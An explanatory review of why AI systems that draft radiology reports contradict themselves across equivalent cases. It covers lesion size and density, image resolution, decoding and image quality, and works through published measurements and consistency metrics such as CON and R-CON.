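# Conflicting reports from AI systems that describe medical images: lesion variation, testing and clinicians' trust

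## What report generators do and when two reports conflict

A report generator is an AI system that takes one or more medical images and writes a free-text report on them, as a radiologist would. Suppose a hospital runs one on the chest X-rays of two patients who both have a little fluid around each lung (pleural effusion). The system writes "small bilateral pleural effusions" for one patient and "no pleural effusion" for the other. The fluid lies a bit differently in the two images, and one patient sat more upright, but a radiologist would report the same finding for both. The second report is wrong, and the doctor who receives it gets no hint of the error. *ICON* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pair to introduce the term "inter-report consistency", the degree to which a generator gives matching reports for equivalent cases.

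These systems appeal mostly because they could reduce radiologists' workload. Huang, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Automated radiology report generation*, cite a 30% shortage of clinical radiologists in the UK in 2023, and commercial products now draft reports for radiologists to check. The same review lists omitted abnormalities and negation errors among the risks of generated reports, and a report that denies a visible effusion arguably contains both.

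Much of the newest evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a model answers a yes/no question about an image ("Is there a pleural effusion?") instead of writing a report. These answers are far easier to score. The question also specifies which finding to look for, while a request for a report does not, so results from one task may not apply to the other.

### From image to text

Older report generators filled in templates or retrieved the report of a similar past case. Most current ones are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes three parts of these models. An image encoder turns the image into visual tokens, which are lists of numbers that summarise the image. An alignment module converts those tokens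 into the numerical format that a language model uses for words. The language model then writes the report one text token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Write $z$ for the converted image and $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the report. The probability of a whole report is then

$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, z).$$

At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the text, and repeats. Whether the report says there is an effusion depends on whether the next word is "small" or "no", and the rest of the sentence follows from that word. This basic design has no separate step where the system records a yes or no on effusion that someone could inspect.

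Researchers rely heavily on one collection of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR, to train and test report generators. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with 377,110 images from 227,827 studies, a study being one imaging examination with its report. Some papers count 227,835 reports because they include eight that had no text to label. The whole collection comes from emergency department patients at one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2016, so much of what researchers know about report generators is about how they handle that hospital's patients and its radiologists' writing habits.

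### Turning reports into comparable facts

Comparing two free-text reports word by word is a poor way to find conflicts, since "no effusion" and "small effusion" contradict each other but share half their words. Researchers therefore use tools that extract the clinical content first. Three of these tools come up often.

Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) trained CheXbert, a language model that labels a report for 14 observations: twelve kinds of abnormality, support devices such as tubes, and "No Finding". It marks each observation as positive, negative, uncertain or, if the report doesn't mention it, blank ("No Finding" can only be positive or blank). On 687 hand-labelled MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert reached an average F1 score of 0.798, against 0.805 for a radiologist. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed and false labels. CheXbert scored 0.919 for pleural effusion but 0.664 for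 the category "Lung Lesion". If its labels for two reports conflict, the disagreement is therefore probably real when it concerns an effusion, but may well be a labelling mistake when it concerns a lung lesion.

The blank label makes conflicts harder to detect. Johnson and colleagues labelled the MIMIC-CXR reports with two older rule-based tools and found pleural effusion positive in about 23% and negative in about 12%. Roughly six in ten reports didn't mention effusion at all, because radiologists often leave out what is normal. If a generator reports the effusion in one patient but doesn't mention it in the other, a check that only compares positive with negative labels will miss the conflict. Treating every blank as negative would catch it, but would also flag trivial findings that a radiologist might leave out on purpose.

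*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) captures more detail. It defines four types of entity: anatomy, and observations that are definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. It connects them with three relations, "located at", "modify" and "suggestive of". In "small right pleural effusion", the effusion is an observation that is definitely present, "small" modifies it, and it is located at the pleura, which "right" modifies. RadGraph can therefore be used to catch a report that puts the fluid on the wrong side, which CheXbert's 14 labels cannot show. The paper's best model, trained on radiologists' annotations, scored an F1 of 0.94 for entities and 0.82 for relations on MIMIC-CXR reports. Its relation score fell to 0.73 on reports from a second hospital.

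GREEN skips the labels and has a language model compare two reports directly. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained it to count matched findings and six types of error: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier image that the reference report doesn't make, and the omission of one that it does. The model also sorts errors into clinically significant ones and the rest. The score is

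$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{clinically significant errors}},$$

and it is 0 if nothing matches. GREEN's correlation with radiologists' own error counts was 0.63, near the top of the range between individual radiologists (0.48 to 0.64). That is about as good as one could ask of an automatic score. But look at what the formula does to the opening pair. If two reports agree on five normal findings and contradict each other on the effusion, and the contradiction counts as one significant error, the score is 5/6, or 0.83. A high score is quite compatible with flat disagreement about the only thing wrong with the patient.

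### What counts as a conflict

Two reports conflict if they cannot both be right about the same image or about equivalent cases, which are images that should receive the same clinical findings. A lesion is a specific visible abnormality, such as a nodule, an effusion or a polyp. A lesion variant is the same kind of lesion with a different size, shape, density, position or surroundings. Variants are not always equivalent. For example, reports on a thin effusion and on one that fills half the chest should both identify an effusion but describe different sizes.

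Many differences between reports are harmless. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted variation in radiologists' reporting into organisation, completeness, granularity and language. For example, a report may use headings or prose, list every normal finding or only the abnormal ones, and say "cardiomegaly" or "enlarged cardiac silhouette". They had a language model rewrite chest X-ray reports to vary in these ways, then asked radiologists whether a treating physician would act differently on the two versions. The radiologists said no for 474 of 480 pairs. Asking whether a physician would act differently is a good working test for telling differences in style from conflicts.

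Automatic scores often change when a report is reworded without changing its clinical meaning. In one example from Jeong and colleagues, a generated report missed a small granuloma (a nodule of inflamed tissue) but correctly described the pleura as normal, and GREEN gave it 0.833. When they replaced the reference report with a clinically equivalent one that summed up the normal findings in a single phrase, GREEN found no matches and the score fell to 0. Scores based on RadGraph shifted even more on average. Scores based on CheXbert labels were less affected when used to rank generators, presumably because the 14 coarse labels capture little of a report's style. A low similarity score between two reports is therefore a reason to read them, but it is not enough to show that they conflict.

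A system can also be wrong without contradicting itself. If it wrongly reports no effusion in both patients, its reports agree. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on models that read charts and figures, discusses how consistency checks pass errors that a model repeats consistently. Conflict also has to be measured separately from accuracy, because generators with the same accuracy can conflict at different rates. A generator that is right about 80% of small effusions will contradict itself on 32% of equivalent pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) if its errors fall at random. The figure is zero if both reports in a pair are always right or wrong together, and 40% if every wrong report is paired with a correct one.

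### Five kinds of conflict

The opening example is a conflict between reports on patients with equivalent lesions. Conflicts of this kind are the hardest to prove, because someone has to establish that the two cases are equivalent. Hou and colleagues infer equivalence from the similarity of the radiologists' reports, which is practical but misses anything those radiologists left out.

Reports on the same patient can conflict when they describe a frontal and a side view, or X-rays taken days apart. Repeat studies are common. The 65,379 people in MIMIC-CXR have about 3.5 studies each, according to the review *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024). Images of one patient differ less in anatomy than images of different patients, but two different reports may still both be correct, because fluid can drain between visits and a small effusion may be visible on the side view but not the frontal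 one.

A report generator that always takes the most probable next token will normally produce the same report each time it runs on the same image. One that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities can write "small effusion" on one run and "no effusion" on the next. Since the image is the same, the contradiction has to come from the generator. Wang and colleagues sample several reports from a single image in this way and compare them using GREEN and RadGraph.

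Conflicting answers to different wordings of the same request are best documented for yes/no questions. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers No to "Is there a pneumothorax?" but Yes when asked about a collapsed lung, which is the same condition. Rewording changed the answer 3% to 37% of the time, depending on the model tested.

When a developer updates a model, the new version can conflict with the old one. None of these studies set out to measure such conflicts, but the results of Sadanandan and Behzadan allow a rough estimate. On yes/no questions about X-rays from a Spanish hospital, Google's MedGemma-4B was right 59.0% of the time and its successor, MedGemma-1.5-4B, 73.2%. This gap means the two versions disagree on at least roughly one question in seven, give or take the unclear answers, which the study left out. Most users would welcome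 the change, but a clinician comparing this month's report with last year's needs to know that the software was updated, because a difference between the reports may not reflect a change in the patient.

### Why consistency alone proves little

A trustworthy generator must report the same findings when a change to the input is clinically irrelevant, and different findings when the finding in the image changes. An invariance test checks the first requirement, and a sensitivity test checks the second. Both tests came from software engineering through *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which used them on programs that rate the sentiment of a text. Swapping one city's name for another in a tweet to an airline should not change the rating, and adding "You are lame" should not make it more positive. Neither test needs a correct answer for the original input, but both require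 knowing how the edit should affect the output, which is the hard part with medical images.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, had already put the two failures in formal terms for image classifiers. Let $D(x)$ be the system's output for image $x$, let $o(x)$ be the judgement of an ideal observer (for X-rays, think of a very good radiologist), and let $x^*$ be a changed version of the image. The system is too sensitive if

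$$o(x^*) = o(x) \quad \text{but} \quad D(x^*) \neq D(x),$$

and too invariant if

$$o(x^*) \neq o(x) \quad \text{but} \quad D(x^*) = D(x).$$

They found both failures in the same networks. They could replace the visible content of almost any image while the network's output stayed put.

A generator that writes "no effusion" under every image will pass every invariance test, and one that changes its findings at random will pass a fair number of sensitivity tests. Real models come close to both behaviors. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked yes/no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in another patient's X-ray and asked again. The new patient had the same label for the finding in one condition (for example, both had an effusion) and the opposite label in the other. The percentages are shares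 of the answers that were correct on the original image.

| System | Answers changed, same label | Answers changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0% | 100% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered Yes to every question, so it looks perfectly consistent if we consider only the same-label column. Mistral-Small-4-119B changes its answer about as often when the new image has the same label as when the label flips. Gemma-4-26B looks the least stable of the three, but it is the only one whose answers follow the finding. Its 22.3% can't be read purely as a conflict rate, because a tiny effusion and a huge one carry the same label.

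In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary accuracy testing on unaltered images cannot show that a model used the image, because the model can guess the correct answer from the question or the surrounding anatomy. They also note that a model can avoid false findings by missing real ones, or avoid missing real ones by reporting false ones, so a test has to count both errors together.

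The two requirements can also conflict in training. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed that image classifiers made robust to small changes in their input gave the same answer even when the correct one had changed. Training a report generator for consistency could therefore make it miss an early nodule, which is itself a small change to the image.

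## How a lesion's appearance changes the generated report

An early nodule makes only a small difference to a chest X-ray, and most report generators reduce that difference further by shrinking the image first. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing What Matters* that these systems usually reduce an X-ray from several million pixels to about 256 × 256, because their encoders accept only small inputs of a fixed size. The encoder and the language model then work from the smaller image. A slight difference between two lesions can lead to opposite statements in the reports at any of these steps.

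### A nodule six pixels wide

A round nodule 10 mm across on a square X-ray 400 mm wide is 5.6 pixels across when the image is resized to 224 × 224 pixels, another common input size. The encoder in *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) divides an image of this size into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each patch covers a square about 29 mm wide, so the nodule takes up roughly a tenth of one patch's area.

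Where the nodule falls on this grid depends on how the patient happened to stand. If every position is equally likely, the chance that it fits inside a single patch is

$$\left(1 - \frac{5.6}{16}\right)^2 \approx 0.42.$$

In another 46% of positions, a grid line splits the nodule between two patches, and in the remaining 12% the nodule touches three or four. The encoder can therefore receive quite different patches from two patients with identical nodules. Its later layers combine neighbouring patches and can often repair the split, but a faint nodule gives them little signal to combine.

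Larger input images improve performance on tasks simpler than report writing, mostly for small findings. When the developers of that encoder raised its training resolution from 224 to 512 pixels, its AUROC rose by 3% to 4% on three test collections, by 11% on a fourth, and by 36% on JSRT, a small set of X-rays assembled for lung nodule research. (AUROC, or AUC, is the chance that a model scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it; 0.5 is guessing.) *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) compared the same two input sizes, and the largest average gains were for small, localised findings and findings that depend on a sharp boundary.

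*Impact of Input Resolution in Mammographic Mass Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern in mammograms. Higher resolution improved detection of the smallest masses far more than that of larger ones, but the smallest masses still had the lowest detection scores at every input size. On one mammogram with two small masses side by side, one of nine detectors found both at 512 × 416 pixels, and seven did at 1600 × 1280.

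Results from full reports are less encouraging. The encoder in *RadJEPA* (2026) works at 224 × 224 pixels and ranked first on all three measures of report quality, ahead of rivals that used about 5.4 times as many pixels. For 3D scans, *Resolution Meets Reduction* (2026) held fixed the number of visual tokens that reach the language model and found that, past a point, higher resolution did not improve reports on average. These scores average over whole reports, and most sentences in a report don't concern small nodules, so the scores could easily hide a real gain on small lesions. It is also possible that these systems are often limited by something other than resolution.

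### Large lesions found, small ones missed

*ReVision3D* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) supports the second explanation. The study asked thirteen general-purpose models to point to tumours on abdominal CT scans. Pointing is easier to score than a report because each answer can be checked against a human-drawn outline of the tumour. Each model received eight evenly spaced slices per patient, and a point within 5 mm of a lesion counted as a hit. The table gives the share of liver lesions found at no more than 0.5 false findings per patient. The last two rows show a small model that Lee and colleagues trained, which read every slice.

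| Model | 1–5 mL (52 lesions) | 5–20 mL (31) | 20–100 mL (17) | Over 100 mL (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 29% | 65% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8% | 48% | 65% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 10% | 18% | 45% |
| Small model, encoder left as it was | 6% | 13% | 41% | 64% |
| Small model, encoder adapted | 69% | 84% | 100% | 82% |

None of the thirteen frontier models found more than 7 of the 52 smallest lesions, and four found none. Ten of the models found at least 6 of the 11 largest. The small lesions were 1 to 5 mL, which for a sphere is 12 to 21 mm across. If report generators built on such models behave the same way, they will often give a clean report to a patient with a 15 mm liver metastasis, but less often to a patient with a 6 cm one.

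The eight slices did not miss the small lesions by much, since every liver lesion lay on a slice or within 5 mm of one. Choosing slices that cut through the lesions did not raise any frontier model above 43% overall, and showing Gemini 3.8 Flash every slice barely changed its overall result (34% against 36%). Doubling the resolution helped the small model only slightly. Most of its improvement came from adapting more of the encoder's layers to the task and training them for longer. The images already contained the small lesions, but the original encoder had not learned to pick them out.

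Koser, Kirscher and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?*, controlled the lesion more tightly by inserting artificial nodules, from 3 to 30 mm across and at four densities, into 55 chest CTs of people without known chest disease. They asked seven models a yes/no question about each scan and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the answers. For four of the models, nodules of any size or density left the probability of "yes" almost unchanged, although the nodules were still measurable in the processed images the models received. The other three responded to solid nodules: NV-Reason-CT from 5 mm, and MedGemma 1.5 and Qwen3-VL from 12 mm.

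Density mattered as much as size. Only Qwen3-VL responded consistently to the faintest nodules, and only when they were at least 20 mm. These nodules appear as a haze that radiologists call ground glass, which can be a sign of early lung cancer. A solid 12 mm nodule can therefore push a model towards "yes", while a hazy one of the same size may have no reliable effect. Koser and colleagues also transplanted 30 real nodules into the same scans, because artificial spheres are easy to criticise. The four unresponsive models still did not respond. The other three responded to 27, 17 and 14 of the 30, but more weakly on average than to artificial nodules of similar size.

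Size and density don't explain every miss. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) compared five report generators on the same emergency X-rays. One model, Lingshu, left out a large right-sided pneumothorax (collapsed lung) that other models described correctly. In another case, Lingshu, MedVersa and the radiologist's original report all missed fluid around both lungs of a 74-year-old woman. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often such misses happen. The radiologist's omission matters because generators learn from reports like that one.

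### What the training reports leave out

Even a careful report consists mostly of normal findings. In a chest CT report shown in *Decoupling Perception from Generation for Agentic 3D CT Report Generation* (2026), one sentence describes nodules of 3.9 and 4.3 mm, and the next six state that there is no mass and that the upper abdominal organs, liver, adrenal glands, bones and vertebrae are unremarkable.

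This balance matters because of how training works. A generator learns by adjusting its parameters to make the radiologists' reports more probable, one token at a time. In the notation used earlier for the probability of a report, training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, z),$$

in which every token has the same weight. Suppose one word in a report decides whether it mentions a nodule. Raising that word's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.59. Raising the probability of 60 words of routine normal text from 0.95 to 0.96 lowers it by 0.63. As far as this loss is concerned, a slightly smoother recital of normal organs is worth a bit more than a large improvement on the nodule.

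The abnormal sentences describe some lesions far more often than others. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiology Report Generation for Low-Quality X-Ray Images*, counted labels in 32,826 MIMIC-CXR images that they had graded as mildly substandard. Pleural effusion was positive in 29.1% of the images and "Lung Lesion" in 3.2%, or 1,044 images. Those 1,044 are spread across nodules and masses of different sizes, densities and positions, so a hazy 8 mm nodule behind the heart may appear only a few times.

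The wording of reports does little to help a model learn from the lesion variants that do occur. *Diagnosis by Composition* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists 40 properties that describe liver lesions on CT, such as density, margin and the way contrast fluid fills them. The routine reports in the study's data mentioned an average of 1.2 of these per lesion. When a faint lesion with a blurred edge and a dense one with a sharp edge have the same diagnosis, the reports used for training seldom explain how they differ or why the diagnosis fits both.

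### The pull of the usual answer

A report can leave out a lesion even when the encoder has captured it. In *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning*, Moreno-Aguado, Magallón and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder called VoxelFM on about 137,000 CT studies, then froze it so that the systems built on it could not alter its output. They used it to build a simple classifier for each of the 18 abnormalities labelled in CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CTs with reports. They also used it to build a vision-language model that wrote full reports, which they scored on the same 18 labels.

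The classifier had a higher F1 score than the report generator for all 18 abnormalities. Both systems started from the same image features, so the generator must have failed to use some of the information in them. The generator's average F1 was 0.432, and generators built on four other encoders scored between 0.197 and 0.327. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues add that such generated reports look deceptively plausible because they closely copy the format of real ones.

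The comparison slightly favored the classifiers, because each trained directly on the label it had to predict, while the generator had to learn from thousands of whole reports which words mattered. Any report generator trained in the ordinary way has this disadvantage, though. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues consider the encoder the main bottleneck because a better encoder produced better reports. Their results fit both views, since the encoder loses some lesions and the writing stage loses more.

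When the writing stage loses a finding, it tends to substitute whatever is usual. This is clearest with unusual anatomy, where the usual answer is easy to define. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) matched 100 images of rare anatomical variants with 100 typical images and asked 25 models simple questions about them, such as how many kidneys are visible. The models averaged 71% accuracy on typical anatomy and 28% on the variants. Three medical students scored 91% and 83%, so the variants were not especially hard to see.

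The models often gave the answer that would be correct for normal anatomy. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, they answered that there were two separate kidneys 96% of the time. For hands with extra fingers, they answered five in 74% of cases. Accuracy on the variants barely changed with model size, going from 25.0% to 25.9% in one family of models that ranged from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. Warning the models that rare anatomy was possible raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for most of those tested and lowered it for one. More reasoning time changed accuracy by at most 4 points. When leading models had the option to answer "Unsure", they used it for 2.5% of the variants.

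These questions had short answers, and an extra finger is not a lesion. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also about a year old, so current ones may do better. But the situation is worryingly similar to that of an atypical lesion, because the image shows something rare, the training text nearly always describes something else, and the output matches the text instead of the image. Other evidence supports this concern. Models can answer many questions about X-rays without the image, and Gurram and colleagues found that they often still report a lesion after someone has erased it from the image.

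It is harder to tell how much of this bias toward typical appearances comes from the language model and how much from an image encoder that has also learned mostly from typical images. Mayer and colleagues found that reversing the expectation set by the text also reversed the gap between typical and atypical images, which suggests the language model is the source. But the gap remained when they asked two models to draw boxes around the structures to be counted, so a failure to locate the structures may also contribute.

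### How one word decides the report

Suppose a generator assigns nearly equal probabilities to a nodule being present or absent. For one patient, it gives "present" a probability of 0.52 and "absent" 0.48. For a second patient with an equivalent but slightly fainter nodule, the probabilities are reversed. A system that always picks the more likely word will report a nodule in the first patient and no nodule in the second. The probabilities differ by only four percentage points, but the two reports give opposite findings, and neither shows how close the decision was.

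Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, is a common setting. The brain MRI system in *Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI* (2026) uses it, together with a small penalty on words that have already appeared. When two words are almost equally likely, such a penalty could let an unrelated earlier sentence determine which one is chosen. Drawing words at random in proportion to their probabilities would not solve the problem, because with the numbers above, the two patients would still get opposite reports about half the time.

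The effect can spread beyond that one word, because after "no" the model continues with whatever usually follows "no" in a radiology report. On chest X-rays that is often "pleural effusion or pneumothorax", so one doubtful word choice can lead the model to report two findings as absent. If the system then writes a closing summary, the summary will probably match that sentence, which makes the error look better supported than it is.

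How often are models this close to the line? The insertion experiment by Koser and colleagues helps here, although it concerns yes/no answers. They scored each answer by its log-odds, $\ln(p_{\text{yes}}/p_{\text{no}})$, which is 0.08 for a split of 52 to 48 and −0.08 for the reverse. Inserting a solid 20 mm nodule raised MedGemma 1.5's score in 94% of cases, so the model plainly responded to it. But scores also varied a great deal between patients who had no nodule at all. If $\mu$ is the average rise caused by the nodule and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores of nodule-free patients, then $\mu$ was only $0.81\sigma$. Koser and colleagues show that the model's ability to tell patients with the nodule from patients without it is then roughly

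$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 0.72, which is what they observed.

The same approximation gives a rough conflict rate. If the system answers "yes" whenever the score passes the halfway point between the average with the nodule and the average without it, it will find the nodule in $\Phi(0.405)$, or about 66%, of the patients who have it. The chance that two of those patients, picked at random, get opposite answers is 2 × 0.66 × 0.34, or about 45%. The nodules are identical spheres, so these conflicts come from differences in the rest of the chest, which move the score more than the nodule does.

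The words that come before a finding also affect it. Koser and colleagues also tested which side MedGemma 1.5 placed the nodule on. At the first word of its answer, the model favoured "right" for 92% of the scans. When they supplied the opening "The nodule is in the" and took its preference for the next word, it placed 83% of the nodules of 20 mm or more on the correct side. The model had information about the side, but whether its answer reflected that information depended on the preceding words. A report generator produces its own wording, so two reports that begin a sentence differently may give different findings for that reason alone.

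### When the lesion stays the same

The surroundings can also change while the lesion and the patient do not. The commonest case is image quality: patients move, or a technician sets the exposure badly. Zhu and colleagues used a vision-language model, guided by exposure data and standard quality measures, to sort MIMIC-CXR images into three grades. They then ran several report generators on each grade. These are the results for one of them, R2GenGPT, with each score measuring agreement with the radiologist's report:

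| Image quality | Shared four-word phrases (BLEU-4) | RadGraph | F1 on CheXbert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.123 | 0.279 | 0.275 |
| Mildly substandard | 0.092 | 0.255 | 0.291 |
| Severely substandard | 0.095 | 0.269 | 0.275 |

Zhu and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that poor images seriously degrade reports. With poor images, the wording matches the radiologists' less closely and RadGraph scores drop a little, but the score that depends only on which abnormalities the report names is the same for the worst images as for the standard ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate image quality, because the three grades contain different patients. Very ill people have their X-rays taken in bed, where good images are hard to get. Tubes and other devices appear in 51% of the mildly substandard images and 63% of the severely substandard ones, and effusions in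 29% and 35%. A generator may score well on the worst group partly because common, obvious findings are more frequent there.

Repeat images of the same patient would settle the question, and Zhu and colleagues found 100 pairs of them. In each pair, a technician took an X-ray, judged it inadequate and took another of the same view within 30 minutes. Few diseases change in that time, so almost any contradiction between the two reports would come from the generator. They used the pairs mainly to validate the quality grader, which rated the first image no better than the second in 99% of them. They also show an example in which the report on the retake matched the radiologist's more closely than the report on the first X-ray did. Counting the contradictions across all 100 pairs would be much more informative than either result.

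CT allows an even cleaner experiment, because a setting called the reconstruction kernel can turn the same raw measurements into a sharper, grainier image or a smoother one. The patient, the moment and the lesion are then all identical. Moreno-Aguado and colleagues did not run this test, but their results give a reason to run it. They used VoxelFM to search 100 scans for one that shared an abnormality with a given scan. The match was among the ten closest scans 13% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. They explain that scanner make, scanning protocol and reconstruction kernel can dominate an encoder's summary of a whole scan, so the scans it treats as similar are more likely to share a machine than a disease. If they are right, changing the kernel could well change whether a borderline finding is reported.

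(People can also alter images or text deliberately to mislead a model, which is a security problem with its own literature.)

The best evidence on changes in presentation alone comes from brain MRI. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the scans of 90 patients, half with glioblastoma (a tumour that starts in the brain) and half with a metastasis from elsewhere. The models filled in a short form with the diagnosis and the side of the lesion. Khoramfar and colleagues then repeated the request, changing either the order of the slices or the wording. They set every model to pick its most likely output, which minimises random variation.

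The side stated in the report changed in 2% to 66% of cases, depending on the model and how the lesion was altered. The table covers T2 scans, one of the two scan types. The figures in brackets are for outright swaps between left and right.

| Model | Slices in reverse order | Request reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 13.5% (0%) | 12.4% (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% (20.5%) | 12.5% (9.1%) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.0% (6.2%) | 10.0% (2.5%) |
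| MedGemma-27B | 65.9% (11.4%) | 52.3% (6.8%) |

MedGemma-27B had by far the most changes, but most were switches to "cannot determine", which a clinician would at least notice. GPT-5.4's changes were fewer but more dangerous. When the order of the slices was reversed, it reported the tumour on the other side of the head in one case in five, although reversing the order does not mirror the slices and so leaves the tumour on the same side.

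Diagnoses were also unstable. Reversing the slices changed between 6% and 49% of them. Naming the two candidate diagnoses in the opposite order, in both the request and the answer form, changed between 6% and 68%, and MedGemma-27B again had the highest rate. Some of these changes corrected an earlier mistake. On the T2 scans, 83% of the diagnoses that GPT-5.4 changed after a reordering of the slices went from wrong to right. This is less reassuring given that the model was right only 52% of the time before the reordering.

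In the CT experiment by Koser and colleagues, three models responded to nodules, but only NV-Reason-CT stopped responding when the researchers shuffled the slices. Shuffling destroys the continuity of a scan, so it should impair a model that uses the third dimension properly. NV-Reason-CT was also the best of the seven models at detecting nodules.

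## Measuring whether equivalent cases get equivalent reports

Most of the experiments so far changed an image or a question and recorded whether the answer changed. Measuring conflicts between reports on different patients also requires patients who should receive the same findings and a way to compare the reports generated for them. Hou and colleagues proposed a method for both in 2024 and, to their knowledge, were the first to do so for medical reports. This section covers only full reports, not yes/no answers.

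### Picking equivalent patients

Hou and colleagues infer equivalence from the radiologists' reports, not from the images. They measure the similarity of two reports with the overlap coefficient, which they trace to a 1943 article by George Gaylord Simpson on mammals and continents. For two sets $A$ and $B$,

$$\text{Overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)},$$

which is the number of shared items divided by the size of the smaller set.

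To pass, a pair of reports must have an overlap of at least 0.75 between their CheXbert observations, with "uncertain" counted as positive. The overlap between their RadGraph entities, which are words such as "effusion", "small" and "left", must also be at least 0.5.

Take an invented pair. (Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart, and atelectasis is a partly collapsed area of lung.)

| | Patient A | Patient B |
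|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. | Small left pleural effusion with basal atelectasis. Moderate cardiomegaly. |
| Generator | Small left pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. | No pleural effusion. Moderate cardiomegaly. |

The radiologists' reports share two observations, effusion and cardiomegaly. The smaller set has two, so the overlap is 2/2, or 1. Report A has six entities, report B has eight, and they share five, so the entity overlap is 5/6, or 0.83. The pair passes both thresholds, even though only patient B has atelectasis.

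That leniency comes from dividing by the smaller set. If the shorter list has up to three observations, all of them must appear on the longer list, but the longer list can also contain any other observations. A patient with only an effusion can therefore count as equivalent to one with an effusion, pneumonia and a broken rib, if enough of the wording matches.

### CON and R-CON

The first measure, CON, compares what the generator wrote. Let $\hat{e}_i$ be the set of entities in the generated report on patient $i$, and suppose this patient has $N$ equivalents. Then

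$$\text{CON}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{Overlap}(\hat{e}_i, \hat{e}_j).$$

CON ignores whether the reports are right. Hou and colleagues therefore added R-CON, which multiplies it by the overlap between the generated report and the radiologist's report on the same patient:

$$\text{R-CON}_i = \tau_i \cdot \text{CON}_i, \qquad \tau_i = \text{Overlap}(\hat{e}_i, e_i).$$

For the invented pair, the result depends on whether the comparison uses RadGraph's labels or only the words, which neither formula specifies. The generator's report on patient B contains four entities: "pleural", "effusion", "moderate" and "cardiomegaly". RadGraph records the "no" by labelling "effusion" as "definitely absent". If the comparison uses the labels, the absent effusion does not match the present one, and the two generated reports share two entities out of four. If it uses only the words, they share three.

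| | Words and labels | Words only |
|---|---|---|
| CON | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| R-CON for patient A | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| R-CON for patient B | 0.38 | 0.75 |

Hou and colleagues do not specify which version they used. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Extracting and Incorporating Clinical Information for Radiology Report Generation* (Hou, 2025), repeats the formulas unchanged, so the definition is still ambiguous. Anyone reusing CON should first check how their released scoring script handles negation. If only the words are compared, the report that denies patient B's effusion has a $\tau$ of 1, the same as a perfect report. Even the stricter version gives half credit to two reports that contradict each other, because both mention the pleura and a large heart.

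### The published scores

Hou and colleagues scored five report generators on MIMIC-CXR and MIMIC-ABN, a version of the same collection that keeps only the abnormal parts of each report. ICON, their own system, locates lesions before it writes the report. ORGAN and RECAP are earlier systems by the same lead author.

| System | MIMIC-CXR: CON | MIMIC-CXR: R-CON | MIMIC-ABN: CON | MIMIC-ABN: R-CON |
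|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed report for everyone | 1.000 | not given | 1.000 | not given |
| R2Gen | 0.137 | 0.042 | 0.280 | 0.072 |
| R2GenCMN | 0.155 | 0.049 | 0.302 | 0.091 |
| ORGAN | 0.345 | 0.126 | 0.338 | 0.127 |
| RECAP | 0.345 | 0.114 | 0.311 | 0.108 |
| ICON | 0.351 | 0.163 | 0.316 | 0.140 |

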